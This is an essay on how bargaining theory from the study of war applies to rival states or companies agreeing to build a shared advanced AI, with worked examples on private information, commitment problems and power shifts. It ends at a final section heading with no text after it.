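# Uncertainty about who a shared AI will empower: does it stabilize or destabilize agreement?

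## What are the parties agreeing on, and what might they not know?

Several states, companies or groups may one day consider building a single advanced AI system together instead of racing to build rival ones. Before they start, they have to settle whose aims the system will serve and how to divide what it yields, possibly without knowing which of them it will make stronger. Bargaining theory, used in both economics and political science, explains fairly precisely what such parties could gain from a deal and why they might still fail to make one, but it doesn't readily settle whether their ignorance makes agreement easier. On one view it does, because each party wants insurance against being the loser (philosophers call the extreme form of this situation the veil of ignorance), while on the other it only delays the dispute until everyone can see who has won.

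A principal is any party whose aims the AI should serve. An agreement between two principals, A and B, covers both how they share the AI's benefits and who writes the rules it follows when their wishes conflict. One can be equal when the other is not. A and B might split the profits evenly but let A write the rules. Or they might write the rules together, but A gets far more use out of the system because it has more factories and a larger army.

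### Proposals for a shared AI

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that the United States and China should together run the best AI laboratory in the world, perhaps by joining the top talent of OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In their view, disarmament has little appeal for AI because a country that gives up the most advanced AI also gives up the medicine, science and wealth that might come with it, whereas a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. Copying a model to share it costs almost nothing, but a government that merely promised to share its best model could hand over an inferior one and keep the better one secret. The joint laboratory is meant to address that worry by staying ahead of everyone else. It would build one base model and tune a version of it to each country's values and political context.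 The two governments would split the computing power that runs the finished models roughly equally.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project run by a coalition made up mostly of friendly democracies. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founding members 15 per cent between them. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Deciding what the AI should be aligned with counts as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. China could join, but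 not as a founder, because the author presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

The forum post *Freeing Thucydides* is even more speculative. It describes a scenario in which the rivals' own AI systems jointly train a successor or share custody of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

As of November 2026, no joint project of this kind between rival powers has come to light, but Washington and Beijing do have a channel for talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the agreement to open it in September. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun. He described a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents and said he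 expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. This is still far from building an AI together. President Trump does not want to share the American lead, and the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments even to discuss technological cooperation.

### The range of acceptable divisions

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) developed the standard model of such a bargain for states on the brink of war, and his arithmetic also applies to a race for AI. Let the pie, meaning everything A and B have to divide, have size 1. If they fail to agree, they race, and the winner takes the whole pie. A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Both also lose something by racing, whoever wins. The race duplicates spending, and Goldstein and Salib add that it tempts both sides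 to skimp on safety and gives the laggard a motive to attack the leader before it is too late. Let a and b be these losses to A and B, as fractions of the pie.

A can then expect p − a from racing, which is A's no-deal payoff, so A will turn down any smaller share. B's no-deal payoff is 1 − p − b, so B will accept any division that gives A no more than p + b. The bargaining range is the set of shares for A between p − a and p + b, all of which leave both principals at least as well off as racing would.

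Suppose that A has a 0.5 chance of winning the race and that each side would lose 0.1 of the pie by racing, whoever wins. Each side's no-deal payoff is then 0.4, so both would accept any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. Their no-deal payoffs add up to 0.8, so agreement adds a surplus of 0.2, which is exactly what they would have lost by racing. If A's chance of winning is 0.8 instead, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stays just as wide. Unequal strength might change how fair the deal seems to an observer, but it doesn't rule out a deal.

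Fearon's puzzle is why rational parties ever fight. Fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over, and they know this beforehand, so some division must exist that both would prefer. The usual explanations are not enough. No world government stops states from fighting, but that alone cannot explain why they would fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Nor is it enough that one side expects to gain from fighting, since some settlement would give it more.

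The result assumes that there is one true probability of A's winning, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide what is at stake as finely as they like. The last assumption looks weakest for a shared AI, because a single system facing a single decision may have to follow either A's wishes or B's. Fearon thinks that truly indivisible prizes are rare, because parties can compensate each other, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. *Freeing Thucydides* applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that even agents with mutually exclusive goals should prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight, unless they value each other's losses for their own sake. In practice, such arrangements can be unthinkable. When France and Prussia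 fell out over which prince should have the Spanish throne, presumably nobody suggested that the candidates alternate, and a government might find a lottery over the aims of a very powerful AI just as hard to defend at home. Two tuned versions of one model, or a vote on its rules, look like more promising ways to divide control of a shared AI.

Fearon's solution to the puzzle rests mainly on two obstacles: a party may have reason to misreport what it knows, or it may be unable to commit to the deal. A commitment is a promise that its maker will still want to keep when the time comes, or can be forced to keep. He illustrates the second obstacle with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise to leave the other alone, although both would be better off if both promises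 were kept.

### What a gamble is worth

In the example above, the width of the bargaining range came entirely from the cost of racing. Attitudes to risk can widen it further. A risk-averse principal prefers a guaranteed half of the pie to an even chance of all or nothing. Its certainty equivalent for a gamble is the guaranteed amount it values as highly as the gamble. For example, if someone would accept no less than $40 in place of a 50% chance of $100, their certainty equivalent for that gamble is $40.

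A calculation in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In it, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can take nearly all future resources. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Both powers value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000 (economists call this logarithmic utility). The winner ends up four tenfold steps above the loser, so an even chance of winning is worth two steps up from 1 unit, or 100 units. Each power would therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble. Matching the gamble for both powers takes only 200 of the 10,000 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800, and both do better than they would by racing under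 any division that gives each more than 1 per cent.

This calculation includes no cost of racing, so the entire surplus depends on the assumption that the powers dislike risk. A risk-neutral power, which values every additional unit equally, would value the same gamble at about 5,000 units, and two such powers would gain nothing from a deal unless racing were costly. Fearon finds it plausible that most leaders dislike gambles in which they might lose a war, since they normally want to keep the power they have. A principal that wants as many resources as possible to remake the future as it likes might not share that dislike.

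### Who would win, and whom the AI will strengthen

All of these calculations depend on one unknown, which is who would win if there were no deal. A shared AI adds a second, which is whom the system that A and B build under the deal will make stronger. Talk of not knowing "who will win" can easily confuse the two. Forethought's calculation concerns only the race that the agreement would replace. If an agreement were certain to last forever, the outcome of that race would stop mattering once both had signed. But the shared AI may change what each principal could do alone, and therefore what each could demand.

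Goldstein and Salib insist that countries sharing their proposed joint laboratory also split the computing power, because the best model in the world is of little use to a country with 10,000 times less hardware to run it on than its rival. The same reasoning applies to everything else a country needs to turn a model into power. With equal access and equal computing power, one country might still have more robots for the model to direct, better data to feed it, or an army readier to adopt it.

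Suppose again that A and B each have an even chance in a race and a cost of 0.1. They agree to split the pie equally and build the AI. If A then proves better placed to use it, so that A would prevail with a chance of 0.8 if the agreement collapsed, A's range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, which excludes the half share they agreed on. If B had proved better placed by the same margin, A's range would have fallen to between 0.1 and 0.3. When they signed, both principals could have known the exact odds of the race but had no idea which of them the AI would help more. They might also disagree strongly about the race but both expect the shared AI to help B more, because A already has most of what it offers.

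States have long bargained over prizes that are themselves sources of power. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights and the tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that the Soviet Union demanded from the Finns in 1939. The Finns refused, largely because they believed Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. Both sides could see whom that transfer would strengthen, but parties agreeing to share an AI may not know whom it will empower.

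When the range moves, the principals can renegotiate by changing the terms by consent. In the case where A has grown stronger, B might agree to take 0.2 of the pie, which is still twice what B could expect from a collapse. The agreement can also break down, meaning that the principals abandon it although some division would have left both better off. Some agreements provide in advance for new terms. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly, as Forethought explains, because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. The draft treaty for an AI version of Intelsat is also an interim arrangement, with definitive terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

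### Three states of knowledge

How the parties' knowledge compares also matters. Under shared ignorance, A and B assign the same odds, and each knows that the other does. Forethought's two powers share their ignorance in this way, since both put their chances at 50 per cent. Ignorance is still shared if both parties give A an 80 per cent chance and know that they agree.

Private information is something that one principal knows and has reason to misreport to the other, who does not know it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, another forum post, describes how the Soviet Union reportedly had fighter planes fly over a military parade, circle back out of sight and fly over again so that foreign observers would overcount them. AI developers also have a good deal of private information. For example, a company whose unreleased model has disappointed its engineers would not want its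 negotiating partners to find out.

Principals with differing beliefs assign different odds even though neither has secret evidence. An American and a Chinese analyst might study the same benchmark scores and chip production figures, and each might conclude that their own country will come out ahead. Something like this may already be happening. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that the United States has the advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This is an American's account of what Beijing believes. Both governments surely have secrets as well, so the real case probably involves both differing beliefs and secret evidence.

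If A and B shared all their evidence and each could trust what the other showed, any remaining disagreement would come from differing beliefs rather than private information. Fearon excludes differing beliefs from his strict theory because he holds that fully rational parties with identical information should reach identical odds. But he finds it entirely plausible that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions, because the world is complicated and people differ in their ability to reason about it. Such disagreement may well be the usual case with a technology as new as advanced AI.

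A and B may have unequal information about one unknown and be equally ignorant about the other. A might have secret test results that bear on who would win a race, while neither principal has any idea whom the shared AI will favour. Inspectors could then help establish the odds of the race, but everyone would still be guessing about the AI's effects.

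## How can one party's private knowledge of who will gain prevent agreement?

Private information can block a deal because a party that wants to avoid a fight also wants good terms, which gives it a reason to lie about its strength or its resolve (how much it would suffer to get what it wants). Fearon does not accept a lack of information as a sufficient explanation for war, because if B knows something that bears on the bargain and A doesn't, A could ask. Both would lose by racing, so both have some reason to want the truth out.

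Fearon's main historical example is July 1914, when Germany needed to know whether Russia would fight for Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, because Russia would have had good reason to say the same thing even if it meant to back down. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg on 18 July. The German chancellor also concealed how firmly he backed Austria, to keep Germany from looking like the aggressor, and avoided asking the British directly what they would do. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing off had become harder for both Austria and Germany.

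### A single offer

Suppose AI technology favours one of two principals, A or B. Without a deal, the principal it favours gets 0.6 of the pie and the other gets 0.2, so a failure to agree wastes 0.2. B has run tests and knows which principal the technology favours. A has not seen the tests and thinks the odds are even. A makes one offer, which B can take or leave. Both are risk-neutral, and B accepts any offer at least as good as its no-deal payoff.

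If A offers 0.6, B always accepts and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.2, B accepts only when the technology favours A. A keeps 0.8 if B accepts and gets its no-deal payoff of 0.2 if B refuses, for an average of 0.5. Offers in between are worse for A than 0.2, because a favoured B refuses them and an unfavoured B would have accepted 0.2. A therefore does best on average by offering 0.2, and the deal fails half the time. When it fails, both would have done better with a deal that gave 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B.

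If neither principal had seen the test results, B would value having no deal at 0.4, the average of 0.6 and 0.2, so A would offer 0.4 and B would accept. If both had seen them, A would offer 0.6 or 0.2, depending on the results, and B would accept.

| Who knows whom the technology favours | A's offer to B | How often the deal fails | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
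| Neither | 0.4 | Never | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.6 or 0.2 | Never | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Only B | 0.2 | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The danger comes from the asymmetry, since A is no better informed in the first row than in the third. Publishing B's test results would rescue the deal, and so would destroying them before B read them. B gains nothing from the secret here, and would gain only if A were cautious and offered 0.6 every time.

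Whether A gambles or plays safe depends on its beliefs and its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral A gambles unless it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the technology favours B. If A instead had the logarithmic utility of Forethought's calculation, it would value an even chance of 0.8 or 0.2 the same as a certain 0.4, and would be indifferent between gambling and playing safe. With any stronger dislike of risk, A would play safe and the two would reach a deal, but A would give B 0.6 even when B could have got only 0.2 elsewhere.

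### Why B can't just tell A

Before A makes its offer, B could announce that the technology favours B. If A believed this, it would offer 0.6 instead of 0.2, so B would make the announcement whether or not it was true, and A learns nothing from it. Fearon proves a version of this for a state with hidden costs of war. If talk does not directly affect either side's payoff, and the other side does not choose its demands at random, talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

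A party can make its claims believable by accepting a loss or risk that a weaker or less determined party would be unwilling to bear. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who failed to carry them out. One such risk is war itself, so these signals can bring about the fight they were supposed to prevent. They would not help in the one-offer example. Once convinced, A would offer a favoured B exactly 0.6, which B can get without a deal, so B has no reason to accept any loss to convince A.

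Hard evidence of an advantage would be better than a signal, but revealing it can destroy the advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. According to Fearon, most historians who have studied the case closely believe that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win. Similarly, a company that showed its negotiating partners exactly why an AI would be so useful to it might teach them to use the AI just as well.

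A principal may also want to look weak. *How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation* examines states that worry that cooperating will reduce their bargaining power later. It concludes that deep cooperation requires compensating the states it makes vulnerable, which tempts other states to claim falsely that they are vulnerable too. A joint AI project resembles this situation more than it resembles a war. A principal that privately expected to do well from the shared AI could complain that the project would leave it vulnerable to its partner, and ask for a larger share of the computing power as compensation.

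Talk may help more when a principal's private information is about what it wants rather than how strong it is. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* models disputes over a policy when one side's preferences are uncertain, and in that model talk alone can bring peace. A and B might therefore be able to talk honestly about some of the rules their AI should follow, even if neither believes what the other says about its own strength.

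### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Unlike the parties in the one-offer example, real negotiators can haggle for months or bring in a mediator. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked what any procedure could achieve if either side can reject a settlement it likes less than fighting. They used a theorem called the revelation principle, which says that any outcome rational parties reach under a complicated procedure can also be reached under a simple one in which each party reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no simple procedure of this kind always avoids war, no complicated one does either.

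Hidden costs of fighting are less of an obstacle to agreement than private knowledge of who would win. Suppose both sides know that each has an even chance of winning, but neither knows how much the other would lose by fighting. If a mediator proposes an equal split, both accept without having to reveal anything, because fighting would give each side 0.5 minus its own costs. Fey and Ramsay also prove that when costs might be as low as zero, any procedure that always keeps the peace must give each side, on average, a share equal to its chance of winning. A more determined side gets nothing extra, because if it did, less determined ones would imitate it. It can do better only under a procedure that sometimes ends in war. Even when peace is possible, a badly chosen procedure can lead to war. In Fearon's one-offer model, which has hidden costs, the side making the demand always runs some risk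 of war if its own costs are low enough.

Hidden strength is harder to deal with. In the example, B must get 0.6 when the technology favours it. Since B can always pretend that it does, a procedure that never fails must give B as much on average when the technology favours A. That leaves 0.4 for A, exactly what A expects without a deal. Both would therefore sign if a mediator proposed 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, but the mediator could not reduce either share without risking a refusal.

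Now suppose that racing is less wasteful, so that the favoured principal gets 0.65 without a deal and the other gets 0.25. B needs 0.65 to be sure of signing, and A needs its average of 0.45. Together they need 1.1, but the pie is only 1. No mediator or set of negotiating rules can prevent every breakdown, even though 0.3 for the weaker side and 0.7 for the stronger would suit both if they both knew who was favoured. Fey and Ramsay show that a voluntary procedure that always keeps the peace exists exactly when the two sides' combined costs of fighting are at or above a threshold. A rich outsider could close the gap by adding the missing 0.1 to the pie. Fey and Ramsay suggest a superpower or an international organisation for this role, but it would be hard to fill if A and B were themselves the superpowers.

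The two cases differ because B's costs affect only B's payoff from war, whereas B's strength also lowers A's. Uncertainty about who will gain from a shared AI mostly resembles the second case. If the system suits B's factories and army better than A's, B's payoff without a deal rises and A's falls. Private knowledge of how much a race would cost B resembles the first, milder case. The comparison is inexact because Fey and Ramsay assume that what a side hides affects its payoff only if there is a war. A principal with a hidden talent for using AI would also get more out of any given share of it under the agreement.

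Their model also allows only two outcomes, settlement and war. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, add measures short of war, such as sanctions and cyberattacks, and find that some familiar results no longer hold. With these options, a state that privately expects to do better in a war may be less likely to fight one, or may get a worse settlement. AI rivals have many such measures, including export controls and the theft of model weights, so the principal with the strongest hidden position is not necessarily the one that rejects an agreement.

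There is also some doubt about how often private information about strength prevents agreement in practice. If it were a common cause of war, leaders who met unexpected stubbornness should sometimes conclude that the other side was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. He suspects that disagreements about strength may owe more to differing beliefs than to private information. There is therefore less historical evidence for the effect of secrets about strength than for secrets about resolve, even though secrets about strength do more damage in theory.

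### Preparing in secret

So far B has only known something about its position, but a principal can also change its position in secret. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts of power come from deliberate military investment rather than undirected economic growth. In their model, peace prevails when investment is perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters a state from investing. When a state can invest unseen, it may be tempted to complete the shift before its rival can respond. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state has invested.

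A much simplified example with invented numbers makes the logic easier to see. A and B have agreed to split a pie of size 1 equally, and each would get 0.4 if the deal collapsed today. B can spend 0.05 preparing to exploit the shared AI, for example by building robots for it to direct or retraining its army around it. If A stays in the agreement until the preparations are complete, B will be strong enough to renegotiate the split to 0.7 for itself and 0.3 for A.

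If A can watch B prepare, it will leave at once, since 0.4 is better than 0.3. B would then lose both a good deal and the 0.05 it spent preparing, so it doesn't prepare, and the agreement holds. If A can't watch, no fixed pair of choices is stable. B would prepare if it expected A to stay, A would leave if it expected B to prepare, and B wouldn't prepare if it expected A to leave. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with B preparing half the time and A leaving three-quarters of the time, so in half of the cases where A leaves, B hasn't prepared.

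Hidden preparation combines Fearon's two obstacles, because B can neither prove that it is not preparing nor commit to not preparing. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* expects both obstacles to add to the danger of war before one state develops superintelligence, but its author worries more about the inability to commit.

The analogy between weapons and a shared AI is weak in several places. A preventive war can destroy a weapons programme, but B would keep its robots if A left a joint project, and they would be just as useful in a race. A might then get less than 0.4 by leaving, so its threat to leave would deter B less. A would have to use force to undo B's preparations, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would use it over AI: policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction, cyberattacks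 might not work, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), however, warns that governments that feared for their country's survival might even risk nuclear war to keep a rival from getting such a lead. It also considers how a leading state could reassure them, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into its models' specifications.

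Being able to see the other party's preparations also helps less with AI than with weapons. An inspector who finds a secret missile factory knows roughly what it is for. Robots, data centres and well-organised medical records have ordinary uses, so A could see everything B was building and still not know whether B was preparing to dominate the partnership or just running its economy. Much of B's advantage might come from industries it built decades ago for other reasons, and A cannot deter past investments by threatening to leave. B may also not know which of its investments the AI will make more valuable, so it could prepare in complete secrecy and still have no better idea than A of who will come out stronger.

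## Is a power shift less dangerous when nobody knows whom it will favour?

A deal can also fail when neither side has anything to hide. Suppose A and B know exactly how strong each is, and both can see that A will be far stronger in five years. B wants A to promise not to use its new strength to demand better terms. A may be willing to promise this today, but B knows that nobody could hold A to it later. B may therefore prefer to break with A now, while they are still evenly matched. This is the commitment problem of Fearon's gunslingers again, except that B need not expect an attack. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, quote Fearon's remark that a declining state goes to war because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger.

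*War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Powell, traces three apparently different causes of war to large, rapid shifts of power. A state may attack a rival that is growing stronger, strike first because doing so brings an advantage, or fight over something that would itself make its owner stronger. A shared AI resembles the third case if the system that A and B build together itself makes one of them stronger.

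In each case, the side about to gain power must persuade the side that is stronger for now not to act. As Powell explains, it must promise at least as much as the other side could secure by using its power now. Some of what it promises has to come later, when it no longer needs to provide it. If the shift is large and fast enough, the rising side is certain to want to break its promise, so the other side foresees this and acts while it is still stronger.

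Powell thinks private information alone explains some wars poorly. After a few years of civil war, fighters on both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. In the 1930s, Britain became less willing to make concessions to Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted. It went to war with some uncertainty left, but less than it had earlier. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, he saw no way of accommodating him.

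### A shift that both can see coming

A two-period model shows how large a shift must be to break an agreement. The pie is worth 1 now and V later. If the agreement breaks, the winner takes everything that remains, and each side loses a share c of that value, whoever wins. A would win with probability p1 if the agreement broke now and with a higher probability p2 if it broke later. If the agreement lasts into the later period, the stronger A makes the offer, so B gets only its no-deal payoff.

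By breaking now, B can expect (1 − p1 − c)(1 + V). By waiting, B can get at most the whole of the present pie plus its later no-deal payoff, which comes to 1 + V(1 − p2 − c). Breaking is therefore better for B if

V(p2 − p1) > p1 + c.

The left side is what B will lose from the shift. The right side is the most A can offer B as compensation, because B could already expect 1 − p1 − c of the present pie by breaking, and A can't give B more than 1.

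Suppose the AI will be worth three times as much later as it is now, so V is 3. A's chance of winning is 0.5 today and will be 0.9 later, and c is 0.1. B gets 1.6 by breaking now. If it waits, it gets at most 1, because its later no-deal payoff is zero. B therefore breaks now. A also gets 1.6, so together they lose 0.8 out of 4.

Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 0.5 now and 1.5 later, which would leave each of them with 2. But once A has risen, it can expect 2.4 of the later pie by breaking the agreement, so it won't settle for the 1.5 this deal leaves it. Even if A gave B half of what they save by not breaking later, B would still get only 1.3 by waiting.

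In this example, any visible shift of more than 0.2 makes B break. If the AI were to be worth thirty times as much later, a shift of just over 0.02 would be enough. B would also break over a smaller shift if it were stronger now. With a 0.8 chance of winning at the start, it would have more to lose, and with V at 3 it would break over any shift of more than 0.1. In *Unfair Fights*, Schub finds the same pattern in bargaining models of war, where the more unequal the two sides are at the start, the smaller the shift that can undermine a settlement. His tests on past conflicts support this.

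There is also evidence that states respond to shifts they expect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a statistical model to estimate how strong each state could expect to become. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it.

Still, many visible shifts end peacefully. Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, argue that the declining state can sometimes offer its rival a grand bargain, backed by a threat, that is generous enough to make further arming not worthwhile. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that power shifts never lead to war if nothing is hidden and the two sides can negotiate over the sources of their power. States do this when they set up demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes, and Goldstein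 and Salib's plan to split computing power equally is a similar bargain.

These remedies work best when the parties know where the shift will come from. A and B can divide computing power because they already know it matters. If A's advantage turns out to come from its hospital records or the way it runs its factories, they may not think to bargain over these until A has pulled ahead.

### A shift that could favour either side

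Suppose instead that the shift will be just as large but is equally likely to favour A or B. One of them will later have a 0.9 chance of winning, but neither knows which. They split the present pie evenly, and later whoever has risen takes all 3 and the other gets nothing. Each principal therefore expects 0.5 now and 1.5 later, or 2 in total. Breaking now is still worth only 1.6, so neither has a reason to break early.

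This result doesn't depend on the riser making the later offer. The whole pie is worth 4 and neither principal can expect more than the other, so each expects 2 under any later bargain that treats them alike and wastes nothing. Even if the later bargaining were certain to fail, each could expect 1.7 by waiting, because a late break wastes part of the later pie only, rather than part of the whole pie as an early break does.

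Dislike of risk wouldn't change this either. Waiting is a gamble that leaves the winner with 3.5 and the loser with 0.5. Breaking now is a worse gamble, which leaves them with 3.6 and −0.4.

But the shift is no smaller than before, and the eventual loser still gets nothing from the later pie, which is three-quarters of everything the AI will yield. A and B are also no better able to make binding promises. They stay together in the first period because neither expects to be the one that declines, but the loser may act differently once it knows it has lost. The example also requires even odds, and a forecast that favoured A would restore some of B's motive to leave.

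### When whoever rises might attack

Bas and Coe model a similar situation between two states. In each round, the states bargain over a steady flow of benefits, and one or both may by chance acquire a new military technology. If only one state has the technology, that state is more likely to win a war. Both states know how likely each is to get it and how much it would help, but not who will get it or when.

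A power shift that might favour either side can strengthen the motive for preventive war. Earlier models assumed that power always shifts towards the same side. The rising state then only has to wait, so it has no reason to start a war, and the declining state has no later war to fear. But if either side could get the technology first, whichever gets it may attack to stop the other from catching up. Both can foresee that such a war would destroy part of what they could otherwise have shared, so they have less to gain by keeping the peace until then. A state that already expects to lose ground therefore has more reason to fight now.

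Four of Bas and Coe's eight numerical examples appear below. If war breaks out, each side loses 0.1 of each round's benefits from then on. The average change in A's chance of winning is calculated from their figures.

| Example | Chance per round of getting the technology | Sole holder's chance of winning | Average change in A's chance of winning, per round | Neither has it | Only A has it | Only B has it |
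|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, modest technology | A 0.1, B 0.1 | 0.75 | 0 | Peace | Peace | Peace |
| Even odds, powerful technology | A 0.1, B 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | Peace | War | War |
| B twice as likely to get it | A 0.1, B 0.2 | 0.85 | −0.06 | War | War | War |
| B far more likely to get it | A 0.01, B 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.12 | War | Peace | Peace |

When two states are equally likely to get a powerful technology first, both know that war will probably follow as soon as one does, yet they stay at peace until then. Fighting now would bring the damage of war immediately and give neither state an advantage it lacks. Bas and Coe's formula rules out war before either has the technology whenever the average change is zero, no matter how likely a later war is. In all eight examples, the states stay at peace during this period if the average change is about 0.01 or less in either direction,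 and fight if it is 0.06 or more.

When the odds are uneven, the fear of a later war can lead A to attack early. If B is twice as likely as A to get the technology, A attacks before either has it. War will follow unless both get the technology at once, so A can expect to gain only about 0.04 of a round's benefits from peace after the next shift, less than the roughly 0.07 it would need to hold back. If those later wars could be avoided, the gain might be as high as 0.56, and A would wait.

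Bas and Coe use the example with even odds and a powerful technology to explain New Zealand's Musket Wars. In the early nineteenth century, European trading and whaling ships brought guns to Maori tribes on the northern coast. Until then, fighting between tribes had been occasional and fairly limited. The armed tribes began to attack tribes further south, expecting that traders would soon reach those tribes too. The wars went on for almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter.

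Bas and Coe read the Six-Day War of 1967 as a case where the two sides had uneven odds of getting a nuclear weapon first. Israel was much closer than Egypt to building one, so Egypt had reason to attack before either country succeeded. On their reading, Israel took Egyptian troop movements for the start of such an attack and struck first. They acknowledge that historians dispute how much the nuclear programme had to do with the war.

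Uncertainty about timing can also delay a war, even when everyone knows whom the shift will favour. In the late 1940s, American officials knew that a Soviet bomb would end a large American advantage, but most intelligence estimates put the first test at around 1953, and it took place in 1949. Bas and Coe argue that, since war would be destructive, it made sense to put off the decision until a Soviet bomb was closer. Some historians think instead that Washington held back because a preventive war would have been too destructive or morally unacceptable, and Bas and Coe accept that their model can't show which explanation is right.

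Hidden progress therefore makes war less likely here, whereas hidden investment can lead to war in Debs and Monteiro's model. The difference is that the Americans knew that the Soviet programme existed. If they could have followed its progress closely, their reason to attack would have been strongest just before it succeeded. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a dissertation, argues that a rising state can drag out negotiations while its strength grows, because its rival can't be sure whether the delay is deliberate. A principal that expected to gain from a shared AI could do the same, since there would be many possible innocent reasons for delay in complicated talks.

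Bas and Coe also argue that states are less likely to fight over a new technology if they have little idea what it will be. Most technologies have modest effects on the balance of power, so a state that knows nothing about the next one has no reason to expect a large shift. This argument probably doesn't apply to advanced AI. Principals would be considering a joint project because they expected its effects to be large, even if they couldn't say whom it would favour.

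### When a lead changes expectations

In Bas and Coe's model, the states know the odds even though they don't know what will happen. This assumption is especially important in an extension of the model where power jumps around a long-run average that both sides know. A state that is unusually strong knows that its advantage probably won't last, so it may attack while it has the chance.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub, 2017) drops the assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, states estimate the shift from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities, and revise their estimates as they go. Bas and Schub find that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than models without this uncertainty predict. A sudden advantage, in particular, is less dangerous than earlier theories suggest. The paper's tests on power shifts and wars between states support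 this.

In the two-period model, a sudden advantage might be less dangerous if the side that gains it doesn't know whether it will last. Suppose that A's chance of winning has just jumped from 0.5 to 0.7, with V at 3 and c at 0.1 as before. If A knows that its chance will fall back to 0.5, it can expect 2.4 by breaking now and at most 2.2 by waiting, so it breaks. But if A can't tell whether the jump was luck, it may treat it as partial evidence of a lasting improvement. If it then expects a later chance of 0.6 on average, waiting can give it up to 2.5, and it has no reason to break.

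The two papers therefore disagree because they differ on what the parties can learn about the future from a lead. If the parties already know the long-run odds, they learn nothing new from a lead, and whoever holds it will want to use it before it fades. If they have to work out the odds from experience, the leader can reasonably expect to keep some of its advantage, so it has less reason to act quickly. Neither result depends on the parties knowing in advance whom the next shift will favour.

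But learning could also make breakdown more likely. Suppose A's chance has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, and both principals take this as a sign that it will reach 0.9. B can now expect 1.2 by breaking and at most 1 by waiting, so B leaves, even though A's lead would have been harmless if it had stayed at 0.6. This could well happen with AI if an early lead helped its holder build better systems faster, because the principals would then have good reason to expect a small advantage to grow into a large one.

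Uncertainty may also encourage caution for a reason unrelated to future shifts. Bas and Schub (2016) argue in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* that states are, on average, more prudent when a war's outcome is harder to predict. Principals that couldn't tell who would win a race might likewise hesitate to start one. However, these ideas come from the study of war, and a company leaving a joint venture risks much less than a state going to war, so it might not be nearly as cautious.

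### The commitment problem in AI competition

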